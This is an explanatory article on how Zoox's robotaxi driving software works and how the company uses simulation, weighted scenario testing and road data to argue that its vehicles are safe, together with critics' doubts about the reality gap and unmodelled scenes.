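# Zoox's driving software and the use of simulation to show that its robotaxis are safe

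## Zoox's robotaxi, its driving software and its computing on Amazon Web Services

Zoox is an American company that designs, builds and operates robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with nobody at the controls. It was founded in 2014, and Amazon bought it in 2020, as *Robotaxi Reimagined* reported at the time. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. It also has no front or back, because it can travel in either direction, according to Amazon Web Services' *Meet Zoox*. US safety rules assume that a car has manual controls, so Zoox needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides. It received a limited one on July 29, 2026, the first US approval for paid robotaxis without manual controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). About two weeks later it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, according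 to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Its small fleet of 105 robotaxis had driven around three million autonomous miles, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026).

The robotaxi has no steering wheel for a human driver to take over, so Zoox also runs a fleet of test cars. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes them as retrofitted Toyota Highlander Hybrids that meet all federal motor vehicle safety standards and carry a Zoox employee. They have "almost identical" sensors to the robotaxi, according to Amazon Science, and new software drives them under a human driver's supervision before Zoox approves it for driverless use. Because a Highlander has a different body, different brakes and a fixed front end, a good record in the test cars is better evidence about the software than about the whole robotaxi.

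Three terms recur in Zoox's safety publications. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving without a human. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, and any claim that a robotaxi is safe applies only within that domain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The self-driving developer Aurora uses the term similarly in *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), and adds that no single piece of evidence covers every aspect of safety.

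### The driving software, followed through one encounter

*The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, which Zoox published in August 2026 and CleanTechnica reprinted, divides the work of the automated driving system (ADS) into five software functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Localization determines where the robotaxi is. The vehicle carries a detailed map, the Zoox Road Network, which holds speed limits, intersection layouts and the positions of traffic signals. With an accurate position on that map, the software can tell that the van is in a parking lane rather than a traffic lane, and whether there is a crosswalk just beyond it. Zoox names localization in the framework but does not describe the method or its accuracy, so it is unclear how much of this step comes from training on data.

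Perception turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects. Jim Robinson-Bohnslav, a technical lead at Zoox, described the current sensors at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025. (Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted a machine transcript of the talk, so some words or numbers may be wrong.) Pods on the vehicle's top corners hold radar, ordinary and thermal cameras, microphones, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Together they cover 360 degrees and reach more than 150 metres. The different sensor types compensate for one another's limitations. Kai Wang, then Zoox's director of prediction, explained at a VentureBeat conference in 2022 that cameras record fine detail but do not measure depth, which lidar provides.

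While the van hides the pedestrian completely, any of these sensors can detect little or nothing of them. Once a head or a leg shows, perception has to draw a three-dimensional box around the person, classify it as a pedestrian and track its speed and direction. This step relies heavily on machine learning, and Robinson-Bohnslav said that Zoox has millions of labelled 3D detections to train on. According to the abstract of a talk by RJ He, Zoox's director of perception, in AI Accelerator Institute's *Deploying a fully autonomous robotaxi* (2024), the system also recognises whether a pedestrian intends to cross. That ability would matter a good deal here, but this is the company's own description and includes no error rate.

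The prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will go next. The most detailed public account of it, from Amazon Science, dates from about August 2022. In that design, the software drew the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers, each holding one kind of information. One layer might mark pedestrians holding a phone, because they tend to behave differently. A convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, then produced a probability distribution over possible paths for every moving road user. The person by the van, for example, might carry on across the lane, stop at its edge or step back. The predictions ran up to about 8 seconds ahead, in which time a robotaxi at 30 mph covers 107 metres. The software recalculated them every tenth of a second, or every 1.3 metres at that speed.

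Of the five functions, prediction has the clearest case for learning from data. Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, because a recording of a street already shows where each person and car went over the following seconds. Wang told Amazon Science that Zoox's difficulty was the uncertainty of the future, not a shortage of data. The van example shows a second difficulty, which is that a network that predicts paths for detected road users cannot predict one for somebody it has not detected. A careful human driver slows beside a parked van because a person *might* be there, and neither Amazon Science's article nor the framework text explains how Zoox's planner allows for that possibility.

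It is unclear how much of the 2022 design Zoox still uses. Its engineers were already moving to graph neural networks, which represent road users as linked points so that the predicted movement of one can affect that of another. They were also connecting prediction to planning, so that the planner could test how people nearby would probably respond to each of several manoeuvres. In 2025 Robinson-Bohnslav still described perception, prediction, and planning and control as the three main parts of the system, with several possible futures predicted for each road user. In a more recent job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, Zoox asks for experience with reinforcement learning and with transformers, the model type behind today's language models, for work on "learned trajectory" models. The advertisement is only weak evidence of what runs in the vehicles.

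Planning uses the detected objects, their predicted paths, the map and the passenger's destination to choose a path and speed for the robotaxi. In this case it would choose to brake, or to brake and move over if the next lane is clear. Control converts the choice into commands for the motors, brakes and steering. Zoox has disclosed less about these two functions than about prediction. The framework does not distinguish the planner's explicit rules, written by engineers, from the parts a model learned. That distinction would help an outsider judge how the planner is likely to fail.

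Remote staff play no part in an encounter this short. Zoox's remote assistance service, TeleGuidance, helps vehicles that are stuck or face a scene the software cannot resolve, such as a blocked street. The vehicle places a call, and staff look at its sensor view and suggest another path, as a Zoox speaker explained in Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up*. Staff can propose or approve a route but do not steer or brake, and the ADS remains responsible for every driving decision, including whether the suggested path is clear. In 2022 Wang said TeleGuidance was used for less than 1% of total mission time in complex environments. This figure is a poor guide to how often a vehicle needs help, because 1% of an hour is 36 seconds, which could be one call or several. Zoox includes mistakes by these staff, and faults in their tools, in its overall estimate of crash risk.

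### The collision checker

Prediction and planning depend on perception, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the later stages cannot account for that person. Zoox therefore runs a separate collision checker alongside the main software. According to the framework that CleanTechnica reprinted, the checker uses "its own perception and algorithms" to judge whether the main system's planned path is safe, and can intervene if it is not.

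According to Zoox's job advertisement *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, the collision avoidance team works from raw sensor data, without waiting for the main system's list of objects, and looks for near-collisions along the vehicle's intended path. It uses deep learning together with "geometric, interpretable algorithms", under tight limits on computing power. In the van example, a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians may miss a person who is half hidden or in an odd costume. A geometric method can instead check for solid points in the space the vehicle is about to occupy, without having to classify the obstacle. Zoox has had this idea since at least 2020, when *Perception Collision Avoidance*, a patent application by King, Kling and colleagues, described a secondary system that avoids a collision when the primary system has a problem.

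How much protection this adds depends on how often the two systems fail together. Suppose the main system and the checker each miss a hazard in one encounter out of 1,000. (These figures are invented; Zoox has published no such rates in the framework.) If the failures are independent, both systems miss the same hazard once in a million encounters. But if the checker misses half of the hazards that the main system misses, both fail once in 2,000 encounters, and the checker only halves the risk. The protection therefore depends on the checker's miss rate when the main system has already failed, and its overall miss rate is a poor guide to that.

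Some overlap seems likely because the checker, according to the advertisement, uses the vehicle's own sensor suite, so anything that degrades the sensors can degrade both systems at once. Heavy smoke is a plausible example. Zoox recalled its fleet's software in July 2026 because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to the recall report from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. The report's description of the defect covers the ADS software as a whole and does not distinguish between the main system and the checker. Still, a checker that reliably caught what the main system missed should have caught this too, unless Zoox never designed it to treat smoke as an obstacle. Some hardware overlap is easier to remove by design, and Zoox (2021) listed as a design objective that no single failure should make the vehicle unsafe.

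A more sensitive checker also produces more false alarms, and each one is a hard stop that following traffic does not expect. In April 2024, a motorcycle passing between lanes in San Francisco ran into the back of a Zoox test car. The ADS had wrongly anticipated a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard", according to a filing published by NHTSA. The filing does not attribute the braking to the checker in particular, but any system that can override a planned path involves the same trade-off between missing real hazards and braking unnecessarily.

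### When sensor data arrives late

In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Zoox researchers Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) studied how perception can go wrong when data from different sensors reaches the software with different delays. Data can arrive late even when the sensors record at the same instant, because processing and transmission times vary. A camera image's staleness is the difference between its capture time and that of the image that should have arrived. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the software lays current lidar points over an image that is 0.2 seconds stale, the points that belong to a pedestrian may land on a nearby van in the image.

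The researchers made two changes to a detection model that combines camera, lidar and radar. The first was to attach a time offset to every lidar and radar point, equal to the camera's timestamp minus the point's own. Zoox's software already shifts each point to allow for the car's own motion between the two timestamps, but not for the motion of a pedestrian. The offset gives the model the information it needs to learn how far apart in time the image and the points are.

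The second change was to add delays to the training data. In a 30-minute log from a busy scene, the researchers found that lidar or camera data was sometimes one frame late, which is 0.1 seconds for sensors running at ten frames a second. To imitate this, they shifted the correct camera time by a random amount of up to 0.1 seconds in either direction and fetched the image closest to the shifted time, which was sometimes the previous or next frame. They applied random shifts to the radar separately. Few delayed examples were needed, and the model they report on had about one for every 80 normal ones. At one for every five, performance fell on both delayed and normal data.

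They then compared the model with a baseline whose training data had no delays. Recall is the share of real objects that a model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Test data | Model | Recall: cyclists / cars / pedestrians | F1: cyclists / cars / pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronized | Baseline | 54.0% / 74.5% / 37.6% | 32.1% / 52.8% / 28.2% |
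| Synchronized | Trained with delays | 53.6% / 74.6% / 37.5% | 30.8% / 52.4% / 28.5% |
| Camera 0.1 s late | Baseline | 22.9% / 45.6% / 5.7% | 14.1% / 36.6% / 6.3% |
| Camera 0.1 s late | Trained with delays | 51.3% / 73.7% / 34.4% | 32.1% / 52.1% / 26.8% |
| Camera input removed | Baseline | 48.1% / 69.6% / 37.5% | 30.9% / 52.9% / 30.1% |

A delay of a tenth of a second cut the baseline's recall for pedestrians from 37.6% to 5.7%. Training with simulated delays brought it back to 34.4% and barely reduced performance on synchronized data. Recall fell most for pedestrians, probably because they are small, so an error that leaves most lidar points on a car can move every point off a person.

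In the table's last row, discarding the late camera image worked about as well as the new method, slightly worse for cyclists and slightly better for pedestrians. Fan and colleagues say that discarding lidar does far more damage, but they give no figures. They recommend using data that is up to perhaps 150 milliseconds late and dropping the sensor beyond that. Both models in the comparison also had the time offsets as an input, so the table measures the benefit of the simulated delays but not that of the offsets.

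The 37.6% figure comes from a research model that used one camera view and a single frame, on a private dataset. A driving system can track a person across many frames and several sensors, so the figure is not the share of pedestrians that a Zoox robotaxi detects. The paper does not state that the method is running in the fleet. It is relevant to the van example because it shows how abruptly a detector can fail when conditions differ slightly from its training data, and because Zoox's researchers found that difference by looking at logs from real vehicles.

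### What Amazon Web Services supplies

Training such models and testing the software take far more computing than a car can carry, so Zoox rents it from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS stores the petabytes of sensor data that the vehicles record (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and provides the processors for training, checking trained models and large-scale simulation. AWS says these jobs run on "tens of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most machine-learning work. Zoox's chief technology officer, Jesse Levinson, gave the same figure at re:Invent in 2025, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025 - Behind the curtain*, a summary of that session.

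Amazon owns both AWS and Zoox, so the figure comes from two parts of one company, in material that also advertises AWS. Neither account divides the total between training and simulation. The figure is believable for a company of this kind, but no outside source has confirmed it.

The talk by Robinson-Bohnslav and two colleagues, one of them from AWS, describes one use in more detail. His team is training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to cope with scenes too rare to engineer for individually. Zoox's vehicles have encountered a child dressed as a construction flagger, a traffic cone on top of a sign, and a convoy of tanks on the Las Vegas Strip, for which the perception software had no category. The team wants the model to handle such scenes correctly the first time they appear.

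At the core of the design is a language model. It takes in text, camera images, lidar and radar, and its outputs include steering, braking and acceleration commands, 3D detections, and answers to questions such as whether a person's gestures are meant for the robotaxi. The team starts from an existing vision-language model of the Qwen family and trains it in three stages:

1. The model learns to copy human driving from tens of thousands of hours of recordings, and to detect objects from millions of labelled examples.
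2. A smaller, better-quality dataset concentrates on rare objects, difficult driving and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
3. Reinforcement learning on the hardest scenarios rewards good driving commands. The methods, GRPO and DAPO, have the model produce several answers to the same situation and strengthen those that score above the group's average.

According to the speakers, this model was not driving the robotaxis as of December 2025. They described running it offline and spoke only of "potential online integrations". A model this large reasons through a scene too slowly for a robotaxi, which recalculates several times a second.

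The team trains on SageMaker HyperPod, an AWS service that manages clusters of GPUs. The speaker who leads Zoox's distributed training said the most important feature for Zoox was the option to reserve costly GPU machines in advance, because it cannot get them on demand. Zoox also wanted automatic recovery from hardware faults. A training run lasts two or three days, and on Zoox's older system an engineer had to restart failed machines by hand, so a fault at night could waste six or seven hours of expensive computing. HyperPod replaces the failed machine and resumes training from the last saved copy of the model. The speakers said that Zoox had gone from models of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to regular training at 7 billion, and was working towards 32 billion. The software splits each of these larger models across the GPUs within a machine so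 that it fits, and runs copies on several machines in parallel.

In its summary of the conference, AWS reported 95% GPU utilization across more than 64 GPUs. Utilization measures how busy the chips are, not how well the model drives. The GPU count suggests that foundation-model training uses a small part of the tens of thousands of GPUs, with the rest presumably going to simulation, validation and smaller models. AWS also reported up to 4 terabytes of vehicle data an hour, uploaded at up to 400 gigabits a second. A connection that fast would move 4 terabytes in 80 seconds, so the hourly figure probably describes what a vehicle records.

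Simulation is Zoox's most important use of this capacity for assessing safety, but the amount of capacity is very weak evidence that the robotaxis are safe. More GPUs let Zoox run the pedestrian and the van through more variations, with the person walking faster, the van parked further out or the road wet, and get results sooner. But if the simulated pedestrian hesitates where real ones keep walking, a million runs will give a very precise but inaccurate estimate of the crash rate.

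## Zoox's case for clearing driverless software by simulation and analysis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove millions of miles with human supervisors at the wheel before it began driverless operations. Zoox could not do the same with its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Qi Hommes, Zoox's vice president of system design and mission assurance, told Axios that the company therefore had to take "a more analytical simulation, data-based approach". Zoox estimates how often its robotaxis will crash, compares the estimate with the record of human drivers, and allows new software onto public roads without a driver only if the estimate is good enough. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* describes the method.

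Zoox has reasons beyond necessity to use this approach. Miles are evidence about the software that drove them, and developers keep changing their software. A simulator can put a new version through a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van 100,000 times before that version has driven anywhere, and a failure hurts nobody. Waymo relies on simulation too, despite its mileage. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of more than 13,000 emergency scenarios. Waymo scores all of them in simulation, because running that many on a track for every release is not feasible. Zoox goes further than that test by turning its results into a predicted crash rate for the whole service.

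### The risk measure and the human benchmark

Zoox calls its main measure CIF, for collision, injury and fatality. It is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, so a higher figure is better. It includes minor injuries, starting from the lowest grade of a standard medical scale. The estimate covers harm to anyone in a collision, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and the occupants of other vehicles.

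CIF combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operations around it. For the vehicle, Zoox follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how critical it is, calculate how well the design handles known hardware faults, and then inject faults in simulation and on closed courses. For operations, they estimate the risk from remote assistance.

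The combined risk is found by adding the collision rates for each cause, not the miles between collisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software causes one collision per 2.5 million miles, and that vehicle faults and operations each cause one per 10 million. In 10 million miles, the software would cause four collisions and the other two sources one each. That makes six collisions, or one per 1.67 million miles. Hommes told Axios that no other company, as far as Hommes knew, adds up all of these risks. Including vehicle faults and operations makes the estimate stricter than one for the software alone.

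Zoox derives the target from data on human drivers. It uses two databases from the regulator NHTSA, one a sample of crash reports and the other a record of fatal crashes. Kusano and colleagues note that crash databases miss some types of collision. Zoox's third source, the SHRP2 research programme, helps fill that gap because it recorded ordinary people's driving with video and other sensors. Federal estimates of the miles Americans drive each year help turn the crash counts into rates.

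Zoox then adjusts the rates for road speed to match the mix of roads its robotaxis use. Without this step, a robotaxi that kept to 25 mph streets would get credit for avoiding 55 mph crashes it could never have had. Zoox also checks the benchmark against mileage and events from its own test fleet.

Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, Zoox updates the estimate and confirms that it still meets the target, a step it calls safety clearance. Zoox does not disclose the target. It says the target must be "significantly safer" than the human benchmark, but The Next Web pointed out that it neither defines "significantly" nor gives the fleet's current score. The phrase could fit a margin of 10% or 90%. Outsiders can therefore criticize the method but cannot check whether the fleet met the target or by how much.

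### Searching for collisions

The work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers try to list what could go wrong. Zoox names four standard methods in the framework that CleanTechnica reprinted:

- Failure modes and effects analysis supposes that a part has failed, such as a brake controller, and traces the consequences.
- Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
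- Hazard and risk analysis identifies hazards and rates how serious they are.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe control actions, including those that happen when nothing has broken. Zoox applies it to remote assistance, where one such action might be approving a route through a lane that has just closed.

The results determine where the vehicle needs backup hardware and supply scenarios for the simulator. A hazard missed at this stage reaches the later tests only if simulations or road data happen to reveal it.

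In synthetic simulation, engineers build a traffic scene with adjustable settings. For the pedestrian behind the parked van, these might include the height of the van and the robotaxi's distance when the person steps out. Zoox uses optimization to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then generates finer variations of the dangerous scenes. Testing random combinations would waste most of the computing, because a competent driving system avoids a collision in nearly all of them. Zoox does not name its search algorithm, but a simple version would run a batch of scenes, keep the ones in which the robotaxi came closest to the pedestrian, alter those slightly and run them again.

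The scenes also need believable traffic. *Scenario Diffusion* (Pronovost, Ganesina and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier Zoox project to generate it with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible result remains. The user supplies a map and, optionally, a description of one or more vehicles, and the model fills in the rest. In one experiment, the researchers described a car stopped at an intersection. When they specified that it would still be stopped two seconds later, the model generated cross traffic. When they specified that it would be moving by then, the model gave traffic in the car's own direction the right of way.

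On a public dataset, 89.5% of the points on the generated vehicles' paths lay on drivable road, compared with 90.0% in real recordings. The model did worse in unfamiliar places. A second set of experiments used 6 million scenes that Zoox had collected in three cities and on a research campus. A version trained only on the campus scenes generated cars facing the wrong way in Las Vegas.

The 2023 model generated four seconds of motion, and only for vehicles. It produced boxes and paths, not sensor data, so it could test planning but not perception. Researchers have since built generators designed to produce dangerous scenes. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), such models can produce traffic that looks right but moves unrealistically unless developers add physical constraints or filter the output. Zoox does not say in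 the framework whether its safety tests use Scenario Diffusion or a successor.

The most detailed public example of Zoox searching for collisions comes from its product security team. *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands* (Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes a test of whether a robotaxi stays safe when remote staff suggest a bad path. The team adapted fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system altered inputs and checks for failures. They took more than 300 driving situations, added a suggested path to each, and let the fuzzer move the path's points forwards, backwards or sideways. In some runs the fuzzer also changed when the robotaxi began to reverse, or added an emergency stop. It used the robotaxi's behaviour in each run to choose the next input.

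More than 50,000 altered scenarios produced three valid collisions. The slides cover three cases:

- The robotaxi pulls out of a parking spot, with stationary vehicles and one moving vehicle ahead.
- It reverses into an intersection while another vehicle crosses behind it.
- It turns right with one moving vehicle ahead and another behind.

All the collisions happened in simulation, on software that was already outdated. A third-party summary of the talk, Conference Intel's *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience* (2025), attributes collisions to a subtle bug in the prediction module. The slides show the system before and after an improvement but do not name the module. If the attribution is right, the team found a fault in the driving software while testing bad suggestions from people, which is a good argument for this kind of search.

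However, the three collisions in 50,000 runs don't measure how often the robotaxis would crash under commands from remote staff. Hu, de Nicola and colleagues explain in *Scenario Fuzzer* that the fuzzer optimizes its commands to expose as many weaknesses as possible, which remote staff presumably don't do.

### From simulated collisions to a crash rate

Zoox therefore weights its synthetic results by how often its fleet meets each kind of situation on the road. It describes this step in one sentence and gives no formula, but the simplest form is:

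crash rate = sum of (scenario frequency × crash probability)

The frequency is the number of times the scenario occurs per mile, and the probability is the chance of a crash each time it does. Here is an example with three scenarios and invented numbers:

| Scenario | Times per mile | Chance of a collision each time | Times in 10 million miles | Collisions in 10 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
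| Left turn | 0.5 | 2 in 10 million | 5 million | 1 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.01 | 2 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Another car cuts in | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 |

Four collisions in 10 million miles is one per 2.5 million. The pedestrian scenario is the rarest of the three and accounts for half the collisions. If a software update halved the chance of a collision in that scenario, the total would fall to three, or one per 3.3 million miles.

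The same arithmetic works within a scenario, so weighting can correct for a search deliberately aimed at dangerous cases. Suppose the search finds that the robotaxi hits the pedestrian in one run out of 50 when the person steps out at night, at close range, from behind a tall van. If one step-out in 1,000 happens like that and the rest are harmless, the chance of a collision across all step-outs is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 2 in 100,000, which is the figure in the table.

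Weighting also helps in comparing software versions. An adaptive search may find different scenes for each version, which makes two versions hard to compare, so Kusano and colleagues used a fixed set of scenes for Waymo's emergency tests. Zoox can in principle compare versions even when the scenes differ, because it converts each result into collisions per mile.

The frequencies have to come from the roads where the robotaxis will drive. Waymo found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in its San Francisco and central Phoenix service areas as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. If the pedestrian scenario in the table became eight times as common, the total would rise from 4 collisions to 18, with no change in the software. Zoox plans to expand its paid service from Las Vegas to San Francisco, Austin and Miami, so it will need frequencies for each city.

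The calculation for injuries and deaths also requires the probability that a collision hurts or kills somebody. Zoox does not explain in the framework how it estimates this probability. Waymo calculates it from the physics of the simulated impact, and for pedestrians and cyclists, from the speed at which the vehicle hits them.

### Replays and closed courses

In log-based simulation, Zoox replays recordings of its fleet's real drives through the latest software to see how that version would have driven. Because most driving is uneventful, Zoox uses a machine-learning model to select a sample that over-represents rare and safety-critical moments. Any estimate from that sample needs to correct for the selection. If the model picks dangerous moments ten times as often as they occur, each one should count for a tenth. Zoox does not describe how it handles this.

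Nobody has to imagine the scene in a replay, but the recorded traffic cannot react to the new software. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, a real driver behind would probably brake too, while the recorded one carries on as recorded. *The Virtual Road Ahead*, by the self-driving truck developer Kodiak, gives this as one reason to build synthetic scenes as well. Another reason is that a company cannot replay a scene it has never recorded. Zoox has also patented a way to combine the two methods by using recorded data to place objects in a simulation (Ashayer, Cahoon and Kabirzadeh, 2025, *Instantiating objects in a simulated environment based on log data*).

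Neither method works well for scenes that are rare in recordings and hard to simulate because the difficulty lies in what the sensors detect. Zoox stages these scenes on closed courses, where it can repeat them safely, but it gives no examples or numbers. Waymo's track tests, which Kusano and colleagues describe in detail, included a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck and a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk. Waymo used mannequins when a scene was too dangerous for people, and it kept the sensor recordings so that it could test later software versions on the same scene in simulation.

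### Scenes too rare to affect the estimate

Because the estimate weights each scene by how often it occurs, the robotaxi could crash every time it meets a rare scene and still meet its target. If the table above included a scene that occurs once in 100 million miles and always ends in a crash, that scene would add a tenth of a collision per 10 million miles. The estimate would change only from one collision per 2.5 million miles to one per 2.44 million.

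Zoox acknowledges in the framework that a measure like CIF does not adequately cover such cases. It keeps a separate set of rare collision-avoidance scenarios, especially ones with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass, the robotaxi must do at least as well in simulation as "nominal human drivers". Zoox does not define "nominal", which matters because an alert driver is much harder to match than one who is looking at a phone.

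By 2022, Waymo had published its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Its reaction time is based on data from human drivers and is shorter when a hazard develops abruptly than when it builds up slowly. Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then credits the model with the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing how each response will end.

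Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human always drives as well as NIEON. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was responding to somebody else's mistake.

Waymo compared its software with this model in the 13,000 scenarios, just under half of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. Waymo required the software to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury, and it did. This requirement applied within each group, across all the vehicle scenarios together, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

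Waymo left out frequency weights because it was testing competence in each kind of emergency, not predicting a crash rate. The groups also prevent good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. A single sum like CIF can hide them, so Zoox's separate test set is important. Zoox does not say how many scenarios the set contains or whether the robotaxi has to pass each type.

It is hard to make any such set of scenarios complete. Waymo reviewed 419 collisions simulated from occasions when a test driver had taken over from the software on the road. In 106 of them (25%), the situation was missing from its scenario database. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but it found the gaps only because it had extensive road testing to compare with the database.

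### Road tests and checks on the simulator

The supervised road drives in the retrofitted test cars come last, after the simulations and closed-course tests. Clearance also depends on measures outside CIF, including near misses and compliance with traffic rules.

Most of the estimate still depends on the simulator, and Zoox's job advertisements describe how the company checks it more specifically than the framework does. One advertisement is for a *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer* to analyse how realistic the simulator is and how well it predicts driving on real roads. Another is for a *Software Systems Engineer* to work on a "next-generation" simulator that uses generative AI and produces artificial sensor data. If that data is realistic, simulation could test perception as well as planning. The job includes measuring the accuracy of the simulated sensors, road users and surroundings, and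 comparing the simulator's output with real data to find the causes of errors. Zoox evidently takes the problem seriously, but the advertisements contain no results.

Zoox also checks its final prediction against its fleet's record on the road. Hommes told Axios that the company began with a small fleet, compared its record with the calculated risk, and regularly updated the data. After 3 million miles, Hommes said, Zoox has "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction". Outsiders cannot yet verify that confidence because the framework includes neither the predicted rate nor the observed one. The check is also internal, as Hommes's department both constructs the safety case and validates that the vehicles are safe, according to a Zoox advertisement for a simulation test engineer.

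Waymo has published more than Zoox about how it tests its simulator. Before each launch of driverless service in a new area, it repeated about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car could safely hit. Kusano and colleagues give two conditions for accepting the simulator. It had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one, so that any error made the software look worse. They also ran the whole evaluation about ten times on unchanged software, and the collision score nearly always stayed within 1.5%. Zoox's framework includes no equivalent conditions for accepting the simulator and no figures comparing simulated with real driving.

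## The case that simulation cannot establish safety on its own

Zoox's estimate can only be as good as its simulator and its list of scenarios. Critics doubt both, and their doubts apply to every developer that tests in simulation. They also object in general to judging safety by one risk figure, and this objection closely fits Zoox's CIF measure. A doubt specific to Zoox is whether its robotaxis have driven far enough to confirm the company's calculations.

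### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. When a simulator is easier than the road, the software passes tests that it would fail on a real street, which gives engineers false confidence. They also waste time on faults the vehicle does not have when a simulator is harder than the road and produces false alarms.

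For the pedestrian behind the parked van, the gap could come from the sensors, if the simulated lidar returns a cleaner outline of a half-hidden leg than real lidar would. It could also come from the behaviour of other road users, if the simulated pedestrian stops at the edge of the lane where a real one would keep walking, or from the vehicle dynamics, if the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well.

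Such errors matter most when the outcome is close. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph and starts to brake with a pedestrian 13 metres ahead. If the simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops in 11.2 metres. If the real road allows only 6, the vehicle needs 15 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 11 mph. If the pedestrian were 20 metres ahead, the vehicle would stop in time at either deceleration. Zoox deliberately searches for scenes in which a collision is likely, so many of its most informative tests are probably close ones.

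Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that running a simulation more times reduces the random error in the result but does not correct any error in the model.

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same scene in both. Of the 235 studies, 132 made some kind of direct comparison. Fremont and colleagues, for example, specified scenarios in a simulator and then repeated them with a real car. Stocco and colleagues compared a small-scale vehicle with its digital copy. Using a small vehicle is cheaper, but the results may not carry over to a full-size car.

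Sensor comparisons were the most common measurement, in 107 studies. A typical one checks whether a detector finds as many objects in simulated images as in real ones. Driving behaviour, such as speed or path, was measured in 96 studies, vehicle dynamics in 37, and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Only 61 studies covered more than one of these four, and three covered them all. The shortage of studies that combine these measurements is serious for Zoox's purpose, because a more realistic image may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a passed test into a crash.

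A simulator that delivered every camera image on time would have missed the drop in pedestrian detection caused by the late images that Fan and colleagues studied at Zoox.

The survey includes only peer-reviewed work and leaves out industrial reports, so developers may know more about their simulators than the published research suggests.

Zoox can reply that it does not rely on simulation alone where simulation is weakest. It stages scenes that are hard for the sensors on closed courses, and it tests vehicle faults with real hardware connected to simulated inputs. A simulator also doesn't have to be perfect, because a developer who knows the size and direction of its error can allow for it. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe one method, Sim2Val, that uses paired real and simulated measurements to improve estimates of real performance.

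Physical tests are good evidence against the claim that simulation is useless, but they check the simulator only in the conditions they cover. Tests on a dry track in daylight reveal little about how well it models a wet street at night. Zoox's supervised road drives use the Toyota test cars, so they cannot show whether the simulator models the robotaxi's own brakes correctly.

### Scenes that nobody modelled

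A scenario missing from Zoox's list adds nothing to the estimated collision rate, however dangerous it is. In the invented example from the previous section, three scenarios produced four collisions in 10 million miles, or one per 2.5 million. Suppose the robotaxis also meet a scenario that nobody modelled once every 500,000 miles, and crash in 20% of those encounters. In 10 million miles they would meet it 20 times and crash four times, bringing the total to eight collisions. The real rate would be one collision per 1.25 million miles, twice the estimate, which would still be one per 2.5 million.

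Engineers would probably find a single gap that large quickly. The fleet would meet the scene about six times in 3 million miles, and engineers could add it to the simulator. Many tiny gaps are a harder problem. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving presents this problem. He compares it with a lottery, where the results of a million tickets will almost certainly not include the grand prize, although the prize exists. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, but there are so many rare ways to have one that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

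If 1,000 different scenes were missing instead of one, road monitoring would find few of them. Suppose the robotaxis meet each scene once in 500 million miles and again crash 20% of the time. The combined risk is still four extra collisions in 10 million miles, but in 3 million miles the fleet meets only about six of the scenes. Fixing all six would remove 0.6% of the hidden risk.

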